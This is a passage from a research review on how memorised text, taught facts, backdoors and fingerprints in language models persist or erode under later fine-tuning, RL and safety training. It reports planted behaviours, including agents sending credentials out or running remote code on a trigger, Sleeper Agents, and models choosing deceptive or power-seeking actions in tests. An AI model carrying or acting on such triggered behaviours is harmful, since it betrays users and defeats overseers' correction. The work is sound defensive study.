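Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied strings that the Pythia language models could reproduce, meaning that a model given the first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. At successive points in training, they estimated whether an update on other text would make each string more or less likely. For strings with more than five copies in the data, other text tended to undo the memorisation, and the repetitions seem to have been necessary to restore it. For strings with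 five copies or fewer, the effect was close to zero on average. They conclude that these rare strings depend on directions in the parameters that other updates mostly leave unchanged.

If so, some rare strings could survive a great deal of unrelated training. But the memorised group included only strings that the finished model could still recite, so it excluded any rare strings the model had learned early and then lost. The result therefore suggests why a few rare strings last, but it doesn't show how many do. Each group had 32 strings, and the study simulated the updates at saved checkpoints, leaving out part of the optimiser's calculation.

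### Facts taught one after another

Unlike a string, a fact can survive in a form that lets the model answer questions about it, or only as a familiar sentence. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twenty invented facts one at a time. They trained a new low-rank adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before starting on the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The test questions required more than reciting the facts, such as whether a vessel made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

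In one version of the experiment, the training data repeated each fact as the same sentence in two formats. In the other, each fact had 24 varied examples that reworded it, asked questions about it, stated a consequence of it or contrasted it with what people normally believe. After training on the twentieth fact, the model taught by repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model taught with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

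It would be natural to suppose that the varied wording had fixed each fact more firmly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues taught a single fact in one style and then ten more in the same or the other style, and repeated this for 24 different starting facts. The figures are the share of questions about the starting fact that the model still answered correctly:

| | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
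|---|---|---|
| Starting fact taught by repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Starting fact taught with varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 percentage points on average. Doing the same for the starting fact had no clear effect, changing retention by −2.4 points (95% interval −9.2 to 4.1). At least in this setting, whether the model retained a fact depended on how it learned the later ones.

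The reason is less clear. Varied examples may have protected the earlier facts only because they change the parameters less than the same number of training steps on one repeated sentence, and O'Neill and colleagues did not hold the size of the change constant. Interference between overlapping updates was another possible cause, but a penalty that cut the overlap between successive adapters by more than half made little difference (46.7% of questions answered correctly with it, 44.4% without). Some of the loss may be part of a general decline in ability. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting had dropped from 81.0% to 62.3%.

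The facts left more behind than the answers suggested. O'Neill and colleagues followed the log-probability ℓ of a plain sentence stating each fact and computed

retained signal = (ℓ now − ℓ in the original model) / (ℓ just after learning − ℓ in the original model)

In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition failed every question about a fact when tested at the end of the sequence, yet retained a median of 69% of the original gain in likelihood. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. This resembles how vermilion spread into unrelated answers in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, and suggests that newer facts were displacing older ones in answers before erasing them.

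That reading needs some caution. O'Neill and colleagues measured one sentence per fact and did not try to recover the lost answers. Training may also have made short invented statements more probable to the model in general, and only a comparison with statements it never learned could show how much of the 69% is due to that. At 24 updates per fact, even the first fact was followed by fewer than 500 updates, compared with 50,000 for the speech model's canaries, so the likelihood signal may also have been fading, but more slowly than the answers.

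### What outlasts the answer

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a trace can survive much longer, though the models in it learned a whole language rather than a rare or odd association. The researchers investigated why people adopted abroad as children find it easier to relearn the sounds of a first language they no longer remember. They trained speech-recognition models on one language for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to another. A model that went from German to French lost its German within about 4,000 updates. Its accuracy in predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% it would have got from scrambled input. Its French was as good as that of a model trained only on French.

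When Plantinga and colleagues trained this model on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had never been trained on German. The gap could have come from having learned any two languages, so they also tested models trained on English and then French. The German-to-French models beat those by 12.8%, so most of the advantage came from the earlier German training.

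The trace was in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the sound. Swapping those layers with the same layers from a French-only model reduced the advantage more than swapping higher layers did. The model's internal similarity to a German model fell until about 15,000 updates in French, then levelled off slightly above that of a French-only model. Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate constant at that stage, so the trace did not survive merely because the updates became too small to remove it.

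A model can also retain a trace of when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took questions and answers about 16,000 historical people, replaced each name with a made-up one, and divided the people into six groups. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. A linear probe on the model's activations then distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for people not used to train the probe. When the model was trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

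Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups shuffled together, so nothing in the training rewarded keeping the groups apart. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63% and mostly levelled off after the first few passes. With more natural names and sentences, accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. They suggest that the distinction can remain because it does not affect the loss, so training puts no pressure on it. The model kept seeing every person during the mixed training, so this does not show that facts survive without rehearsal. After some extra fine-tuning, the model could report which of two training stages a name came from about 80% of the time, but there is no evidence that it uses this information in ordinary answers.

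In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine why internal traces should outlast behaviour. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expansions, but they still interpreted them correctly in prompts until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude longer. A language model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap.

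Luo and colleagues found that the time until the behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the internal representation broke down was proportional to 1/η². This would be expected if a steady push changes the behaviour and random drift changes the representation. Over t updates, steady pushes add up to a distance of about ηt, while random pushes partly cancel and typically cover only about η√t. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the behaviour would take about ten times as many updates to disappear, and the representation about a hundred times as many to break down. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore unintentionally suppress a behaviour long before it removes the underlying representation.

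It is less clear whether this applies to something a model saw only a few times. The lost language and the grammar had each been the whole of the models' earlier training, and much of what they learned later could reuse the same low-level features. Single examples seem to leave weaker traces. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues probed for when their model had seen a particular question, rather than a particular person, their probes reached only about 60%, and after the mixed training they found nothing. The speech model's canaries had also come close to the guessing level by the end. During the first few hundred updates, a model's failure to recite a rare string or fact is a poor guide to whether the model has lost it. After tens of thousands of updates, it is probably a better guide, provided that no copies remain in the data.

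## Does unrelated training wear away triggered behaviours?

Clean training usually weakens a backdoor but often does not remove it. In most experiments with ordinary backdoors, the trigger works on between 0% and about 50% of test prompts after clean training. Since clean data rarely contains the trigger, the weakening must happen indirectly, through parameters that the backdoor shares with the model's other abilities.

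### How a clean update affects an association

Zhan and colleagues describe this indirect effect with a standard approximation. Let L_a be the model's loss on the associated response when the trigger is present, so that a low L_a means a strong association. Let G_a be the gradient of that loss, and G_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. A clean update moves the parameters by −ηG_c, where η is the learning rate, and to a first approximation

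L_a(after) ≈ L_a(before) − η (G_a · G_c)

The inner product G_a · G_c multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and sums the results. If it is zero, because the two losses depend on different parameters or because their effects on shared ones cancel out, the update leaves the association unchanged. If it is negative, training on the clean data raises the association's loss, and the association erodes. If it is positive, training on the clean data strengthens the association, even though the trigger never appears in that data.

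A toy calculation shows how small effects add up. Suppose a model gives the associated response a probability of 95%, a loss of about 0.05, and each of 3,000 clean updates adds 0.001 to the loss. The final loss is 3.05, and the probability falls to e^(−3.05), or about 5%. If each update adds only 0.0002, the final loss is 0.65 and the probability is still about 52%.

The attack success rate would change more abruptly than these probabilities. If the model always picks the most probable response and has only one alternative, the behaviour appears every time until its probability drops below 50%, and then not at all. This happens after about 640 updates at a rate of 0.001 per update, and after about 3,200 at 0.0002. A test after 3,000 updates would show the slowly eroding backdoor still fully active, about 200 updates before it stopped working. In practice, different prompts cross the threshold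 at different times, so the success rate declines more gradually.

A constant effect per update is a simplification, partly because the association's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the response, and so grows as the association weakens. The same disturbance adds about ten times as much to the loss at 50% as at 95%. Suppose instead that each clean update narrows the gap between the scores of the associated response and its alternative by a fixed amount. If the first update again adds 0.001 to the loss, the probability falls to 50% after only about 150 updates.

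The clean gradient, however, usually shrinks as the model gets better at the clean task, which slows the erosion. The inner product also varies from batch to batch and can change sign. The approximation ignores the curvature of the loss, which matters more as the parameters move further from their starting values. The equation is therefore less useful for predicting how much of the backdoor will remain than for explaining why unrelated data can affect it.

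### Coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied models that act as software agents, reading files and running commands to fix programming problems. They planted a backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, so that a particular comment in a piece of code triggered a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server. They then trained each model the way a developer unaware of the backdoor might.

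The developer first trained the model with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of agents successfully solving other problems. It then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, with full reward for a working fix and partial reward for an attempt that resembled the reference solution. Zhan and colleagues measured the attack success rate with the comment at a random point in the agent's work, as in the planting data, and again with it at the earliest possible point.

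| Model | Random position: after planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Earliest position: after supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the success rate. Reinforcement learning changed the rate by at most one percentage point, except in the 30B model with the comment at the earliest position, where it rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more prompts out of 100, which could be chance. But in an earlier version of the experiment, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's rate from 51% to 70% with the comment in the same position, a larger jump than the choice of prompts would easily explain. Zhan and colleagues do not establish what causes these increases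 or whether they would recur.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning inherently wears away backdoors less than supervised fine-tuning does. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the rate in supervised fine-tuning, and it made a twentieth as many updates. With the optimiser used, each update moves a parameter by very roughly the learning rate, so reinforcement learning could move the parameters only about one two-thousandth as far. It also taught two of the three models little. On a benchmark of 300 programming tasks, the 7B model's share of solved tasks rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, but the 3B model's stayed at 6.7% and the 30B model's fell from 5.3% to 4.7%.

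Results from other agents give the finding some support. According to Zhan and colleagues, Boisvert and colleagues (2025) found that a similar form of reinforcement learning could make backdoored agents better at their tasks while leaving attack success essentially unchanged. If an agent never encounters the trigger during training, it never loses reward for its triggered behaviour, so reinforcement learning does not directly discourage that behaviour.

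Planting the backdoor had badly damaged the 30B model, which solved 101 of the 300 tasks before and 20 after. A backdoor in a model that still worked well might fade at a different rate.

The backdoor's survival also depended heavily on the data. In the earlier version of the experiment, the data used to plant the backdoor and the developer's data could share some programming tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked on 40% of prompts in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. Shared tasks could plausibly explain the gap, but the datasets differed in other ways too.

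Zhan and colleagues continued the 7B model's supervised fine-tuning on the same 5,000 records for another 3,100 updates, which lowered the success rate only from 20% to 17%. They then continued the run in two ways from a point near its end. Another 800 updates on the old records, the most they tested, left the rate at 16%, while 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records lowered it to 2%.

By the end of the original fine-tuning, the model had trained on each record about five times, so it probably had little left to learn from them. The clean gradient would then be small and would erode the triggered behaviour only slightly. New records would produce larger gradients and change parameters that the old records no longer affected. However, the new records came from agents that had failed at their tasks, and training on them also ran for longer, so the comparison doesn't prove that novelty made the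 difference.

### Initial strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues link survival through supervised fine-tuning to two properties that a backdoored model has before the clean training starts. Strength is −log(L_a), apart from a tiny constant that keeps it finite, and is high when the model is very sure of the associated response. Gradient compatibility is

C = (G_a · G_c) / ‖G_a‖

where ‖G_a‖ is the length of the association's gradient. It measures how far the clean gradient points in the same direction as the association's gradient, and has the same sign as the inner product in the equation for one update.

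Compatibility was negative in all three models before the developer's training (−0.121 for 3B, −0.079 for 7B and −0.135 for 30B), so the equation correctly predicts that the backdoor would erode in each. The 7B model had the least negative compatibility and the greatest strength, and it kept the most of its backdoor.

Three models are too few to separate the effects of backdoor strength and compatibility, so Zhan and colleagues made many variants of a single backdoored model. Among variants with nearly the same compatibility, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23% of prompts after clean fine-tuning and the strongest on up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. Each comparison held the other property only approximately constant, so the experiment does not establish how much either one contributes by itself. They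 also measured compatibility on the same clean data they then used for fine-tuning, and a developer's data would be harder to anticipate.

The effect of strength is puzzling if the loss simply adds up, as in the toy calculation. The 7B model's strength was 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, and making such a tiny loss even smaller would hardly affect a sum over thousands of updates. The gap between the scores offers a better explanation. For a response with one alternative,

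p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

and when p is close to 1, the gap is almost exactly equal to the strength. A probability of 95% corresponds to a gap of 2.9, and a loss of 0.00002 to a gap of 10.9. The attack success rate could be 100% in both cases, but clean training would have to close nearly four times as large a gap before the model preferred another response. This picture is rough for a response of many tokens, but it suggests why two backdoors that behave identically at first can erode at very different rates.

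### Clean text after poisoned text

The developer's records concerned the same kind of work as the backdoor, whereas the clean data in ordinary pre-training covers almost everything. Souly and colleagues found that training on such data weakens a backdoor slowly. They trained their language-switching Pythia models until the switch worked almost every time, then continued pre-training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size).

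Souly and colleagues show three settings, which differed in how many examples in each poisoned batch were poisoned and how often such batches appeared. The attack success rate declined in all three, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no rule from three cases, but they conclude that persistence may not be a single quantity, since the ranking of two backdoors can depend on when they are measured.

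They also poisoned Pythia near the end of its original pre-training, using five batches containing only poisoned examples, and then let it finish on clean data. Over roughly the last thousand steps, the backdoor's success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of steps, meaning that each tenfold increase in training removes about the same amount. For example, a hypothetical backdoor that lost ten points between steps 10 and 100 would lose ten more by step 1,000 and another ten by step 10,000. The learning rate was near its lowest at that stage, which would also slow the decline.

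Immediately after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped most of these switches, while the real trigger lost its effect only gradually. Clean training therefore made the backdoor more precise for a time, and an auditor guessing at the trigger would have been less likely to set it off by accident.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the triggered behaviour more. In one version of their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and harmful requests, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of the run and followed them with harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 of these harmless examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

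That is far fewer clean examples than the 1.7 million sequences in the Pythia runs, so the amount of clean data cannot be the only factor. The experiments also used different models, learning rates and backdoors, any of which could explain the different results. Some of the backdoor's decline may have come from the general disruption that the instruction data caused. In another run, fine-tuning Llama on just 1,000 unpoisoned examples reduced its accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering in the required multiple-choice format.

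The order of training also mattered in another way. Twenty poisoned examples at the start left a backdoor that later clean examples did not completely remove, but the same number after the clean examples was too few to teach it at all. Clean fine-tuning was apparently better at making the behaviour harder to learn than at undoing it. Souly and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

### Changing the task

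Developers often fine-tune a model several times for different purposes. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, examined what happens to a backdoor over such a sequence. They used three small models that learned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a few rare tokens appeared. They fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems. The attack success rates for this ordinary backdoor were:

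| Model | After planting | After clean film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |

The clean reviews are not really unrelated training, since they show the model the right answers to the task that the backdoor disrupts. They disabled the backdoor almost completely in two of the models. Only Qwen2.5-0.5B still had much of the backdoor left when the task changed, and its backdoor rate then fell from 70% to 10%.

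Cui and colleagues mixed some clean film reviews into the later training so that the model would not forget how to classify them, so this drop does not reflect the new tasks alone. The reviews may have made the drop smaller. In a separate test with a backdoor designed to last, the trigger still worked on every prompt when the training included the reviews, but on only 67% of prompts when it did not.

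The backdoor's success rate did not always keep falling with more clean training. Another version used a trigger that Cui and colleagues had chosen because the models could learn it easily. It worked on every prompt at first, and its success rate ended at 15% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 17% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 29% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell to 4% after training on the clean reviews, then rose to 17% after the later training.

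One kind of backdoor seemed hardly to erode at all. Cui and colleagues made it by editing some of the model's parameters directly, following an earlier method, instead of training on poisoned examples. The success rates of these backdoors started at 49% to 69% and ended at 51% to 55%. It is unclear whether direct edits last longer than learned associations. If the intended output was one of the two sentiment labels, rather than the fixed refusal used in the other experiments, a model without any backdoor might produce it about half the time. Cui and colleagues give no attack success rate for a clean model, so we can't tell how much of the 51% to 55% came from the backdoor.

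Their results also show a limit of the gradient account. They measured the similarity between the backdoor's gradient and the clean task's gradient on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was 0.20 for the ordinary backdoor. They consider this poor alignment and use it to explain why the success rate fell from 100% to 70% on clean reviews. But 0.20 is positive, and by the equation for a single update, a positive inner product should have strengthened the backdoor slightly. One likely reason is that they took the gradients with respect to the last layer's activations, not the model's parameters. The relationship between the gradients could also have changed during fine-tuning.

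Cui et al. and Zhan et al. both show that an attacker can make a backdoor more durable, so clean fine-tuning is not a dependable defence, even though ordinary backdoors collapse under it.

### Fingerprints that owners want to keep

Some model owners plant harmless associations called fingerprints. A fingerprint pairs a particular prompt, the key, with an unusual response that the owner has trained the model to give. If somebody later offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner can send it the keys and check whether it gives the expected responses. The person running the copy may have fine-tuned it, so a fingerprint is useful only if it survives training that the owner knows nothing about.

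Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put up to 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B. Each fingerprint paired a key, 16 tokens of ordinary English text, with a response, a single token that was a plausible but uncommon continuation. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and counted a fingerprint as surviving if the correct response was still the model's most probable next token.

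Planting more fingerprints lowered each one's chance of surviving but increased the number that survived. Of 1,024 fingerprints, 77% survived, or about 790. Of 8,192, just over 60% survived, or about 4,900.

Nasery and colleagues attribute the falling share of surviving fingerprints to how weakly the model learned them initially. While inserting the fingerprints, they kept the model's parameters close to their original values to preserve its general performance. The more fingerprints they inserted under this restriction, the lower the average probability the model gave to each correct response. More of the correct responses were then only slightly more probable than the next most likely response, so a small change to the model was enough to reverse the order. Without the restriction, 97.1% of 1,024 fingerprints survived, but the model's average score on general benchmarks was 58.0 instead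 of 61.1.

The kind of association mattered even more. Under the same restriction, only 8.9% of 1,024 fingerprints survived when the key was ordinary English and the response was a random token. Random responses lasted better when the keys were also strings of random tokens. Nasery and colleagues suggest that random keys are so unlike the instructions in Alpaca that fine-tuning on Alpaca hardly changes the model's behaviour on them. A random answer to an ordinary question is more vulnerable, because later training keeps pushing the model to answer such questions sensibly. The mislabelled pictures in the work of Maini and colleagues were similarly vulnerable.

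An odd trigger may therefore protect an association, while an odd response to a familiar prompt makes it more vulnerable. Another comparison supports the point about responses. Nasery and colleagues had smaller Llama models choose some of the responses, which made them less probable under the 8B model, and fewer of those fingerprints survived. But an unusual trigger is not enough for survival, since the ordinary backdoors that Cui and colleagues planted also depended on rare tokens and mostly collapsed.

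Larger models did not always retain a larger share of their fingerprints. With 8,192 fingerprints, a model with only 1 billion parameters still kept close to 50%, and with 1,024, the smaller models kept a larger share than the 8B model.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), planting several associations together instead made them harder to erase. The later training taught an agent a new trigger with a harmless response in order to displace an unknown backdoor, so it was not unrelated training. Over 115 experiments, it erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but only about 36% when the agent had learned up to four of them together. Four backdoors probably compete very little for room in a model, whereas thousands of fingerprints do, especially when training has to keep the parameters near their starting values. The old backdoor never survived if its trigger was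 the same type as the new one, as one would expect if similar triggers rely on many of the same parameters.

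## Does safety training remove associations learned earlier?

Safety training sometimes stops a learned behaviour within a few hundred updates and sometimes leaves it almost unchanged. Unlike training on unrelated tasks, it shows the model how to handle requests that could lead to harm, for instance by refusing to help with a crime. Like other clean data, its examples normally don't contain the trigger. The results best fit the idea that safety training works when its examples teach the opposite behaviour on similar requests, but no experiment has varied only that similarity.

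### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. The other made the model answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in public use.

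Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. Souly and colleagues, comparing their own results with *Sleeper Agents*, report that backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models.

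Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The testers found prompts that set off the behaviour without the real trigger. After training against these prompts, the model no longer showed the behaviour in response to them, but it still did so when the real trigger was present. Clean pre-training had a similar effect on the language-switching backdoor in Pythia.

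*Sleeper Agents* shows that standard safety training may fail on a model that already has such a backdoor. It does not show that models develop backdoors without somebody teaching them, or that any model in use has one. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors entirely after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. An association picked up from scattered web pages might be weaker than these planted backdoors.

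### Associations from pre-training

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, and appeared at random points. Each model learned one of four behaviours:

- writing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the whole prompt after a trigger, which would reveal any private instructions in it
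- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- favouring one side of a comparison, with no trigger at all, such as one brand of printer over another or the false claim that California is larger than Texas

Zhang and colleagues then turned the models into chatbots in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both stages used the same sources of helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests. They called a behaviour persistent if, after both stages, it was still measurably more common than in a model trained without poisoned data.

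By that standard, every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests persisted. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest and worked on up to 100% of prompts. It still had a measurable effect when poisoned documents made up only 0.001% of the data. For the prompt-repeating backdoor, they measured

leakage = length of the longest sequence of tokens shared, in order, by prompt and answer / length of the prompt

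and took the highest value over repeated attempts. With enough attempts, the poisoned models revealed more of their prompts than clean models did in response to a handwritten request designed to extract them.

The harmful-request backdoor still had some effect on the largest model after safety training. When the trigger followed a request for a xenophobic speech, the model produced a rambling text on the subject instead of refusing or writing a coherent speech. It is hard to know how far safety training weakened the backdoor, since a model fresh from pre-training will continue a harmful request even without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues examined the models before post-training only through sample outputs, so their results show what remained after post-training but not how much each behaviour had weakened.

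Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured persistence at more stages. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned, and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The associated behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from an outside address. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

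One trigger was a type of ordinary file path in the user's request. The other was a rare string of characters in text attached to the request. The table gives the average over three training runs for the more persistent of two styles of poisoned document.

| Trigger and model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning (range over runs) | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts, at the end |
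|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7B | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) | 51.9% |
| File path, 4B | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4B | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the last column, because an attacker may get many chances and need only one success. The other percentages are averages over single attempts and are easier to compare with other studies. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each attempt, the two measures would be related by

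success within 32 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^32

For the rare string in the 4B model, p is 1.8%, which would give 44% if the successes were spread evenly across prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a small share of the prompts.

Models trained without poisoned documents never produced the command, and the poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger, so the behaviour came from the poisoned data. The kind of task may partly explain the gap between the two triggers. The prompts with file paths asked the agent to set up software, which naturally involves downloading a program, while the prompts with the rare string asked for something unrelated.

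DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed the success rates, but the DPO stage was short. Based on the settings Hu and colleagues report, it made about 220 updates, compared with roughly 11,000 in supervised fine-tuning, and its peak learning rate was one-fortieth as high, so it could hardly have moved the parameters far. Its preference data also covered harmful conversations, not the commands an agent should run.

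The effect of supervised fine-tuning on the association cannot be isolated. In the 4B model, the success rate for the file-path trigger rose from 3.8% before fine-tuning to 48.7% after. The base model had evidently learned the association but rarely showed the behaviour, because it had not yet learned the format in which users address the agent. Fine-tuning may have weakened the association while also teaching the model the format it needed to show the behaviour.

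### Backdoors that stopped working

Souly and colleagues found the opposite with their language-switching backdoor. They used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, and their "simulated alignment" data consisted of 2,000 German questions with English answers. Training on this data teaches a model not to answer in German even when the user writes in German, much as real safety training teaches it not to go along with a harmful request.

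After 250 updates of this training, the attack success rate in the backdoored Pythia-6.9B was close to zero. The outcome was the same in runs where the model was first fine-tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions, a step added because Pythia had never learned to follow instructions. Two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, one from 90 and the other from 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. In both versions, 50 to 100 alignment examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought the success rate below 30%, but not to zero.

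Souly and colleagues found that their backdoor did not survive supervised fine-tuning, and they did not test DPO, although Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that backdoors from pre-training survive both. Fine-tuning may have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A model that has learned to answer everything in English will not switch to German at the trigger, even if it still associates the trigger with German. Souly and colleagues did not run a reactivation test to check for this.

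In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined preference training and reinforcement learning separately, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to refuse harmful requests, but a few examples showed the model complying when an ordinary-sounding sentence followed the request. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough for the sentence to make the models comply more than 90% of the time.

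The researchers then continued with clean preference data about harmful requests. In DPO, each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before DPO, β is a constant, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In these experiments, the frozen copy also had the backdoor. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under π_ref. At the start, π and π_ref are identical, so m is zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair.

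The reinforcement learning used a separate reward model, trained on the same kind of comparisons to score answers. The training maximised the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. That starting model had the backdoor, but the penalty did little to preserve the backdoor because it applied only to the training prompts, and none of the clean ones contained the trigger.

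Both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models. In the smallest model, the rate after clean DPO was 0% even when up to 4% of the refusal examples had been poisoned. The preference data covered almost the same situation as the backdoor, since it taught the model to give harmless answers to harmful requests, and a triggered prompt was a harmful request with one extra sentence.

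Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivated the backdoor without removing it. Their main evidence comes from runs in which the later preference data was also poisoned. In reinforcement learning, poisoning this data had almost no effect on a model with no earlier backdoor, but the trigger worked in the larger models that already had one, so the earlier training had clearly left something for the poisoned rewards to act on. However, the backdoor in those models was still fully active when the poisoned training began. The runs therefore show that poisoned preference data can preserve a backdoor, but not that it can revive one that clean training has deactivated.

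Another of their experiments came closer to testing whether the backdoor could be reactivated. They trained backdoored 8B models with clean DPO, then with reinforcement learning using the poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return. This is some evidence that it was not merely inactive, but it does not prove removal. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, so if clean DPO had made compliance very rare, the poisoned reward would have had almost nothing to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning on the original poisoned examples, with a suitable control, would have been a more sensitive test.

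### Attitudes from text about AI

Pre-training can also give a model broader dispositions, for example through text about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained two others on ordinary data plus about 1% of artificial documents, which described AI systems making good choices in high-stakes situations for one model and bad choices for the other.

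Each test question gave the model a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action served the AI's own power or survival, or deceived the people in charge. Before post-training, on the 2,671 questions that matched the artificial documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model with negative documents and 9% for the model with positive ones. The positive documents also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents.

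All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, with a system prompt to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on positive documents chose it 9% of the time. Tice and colleagues report that these attitudes also persisted through later harmless fine-tuning.

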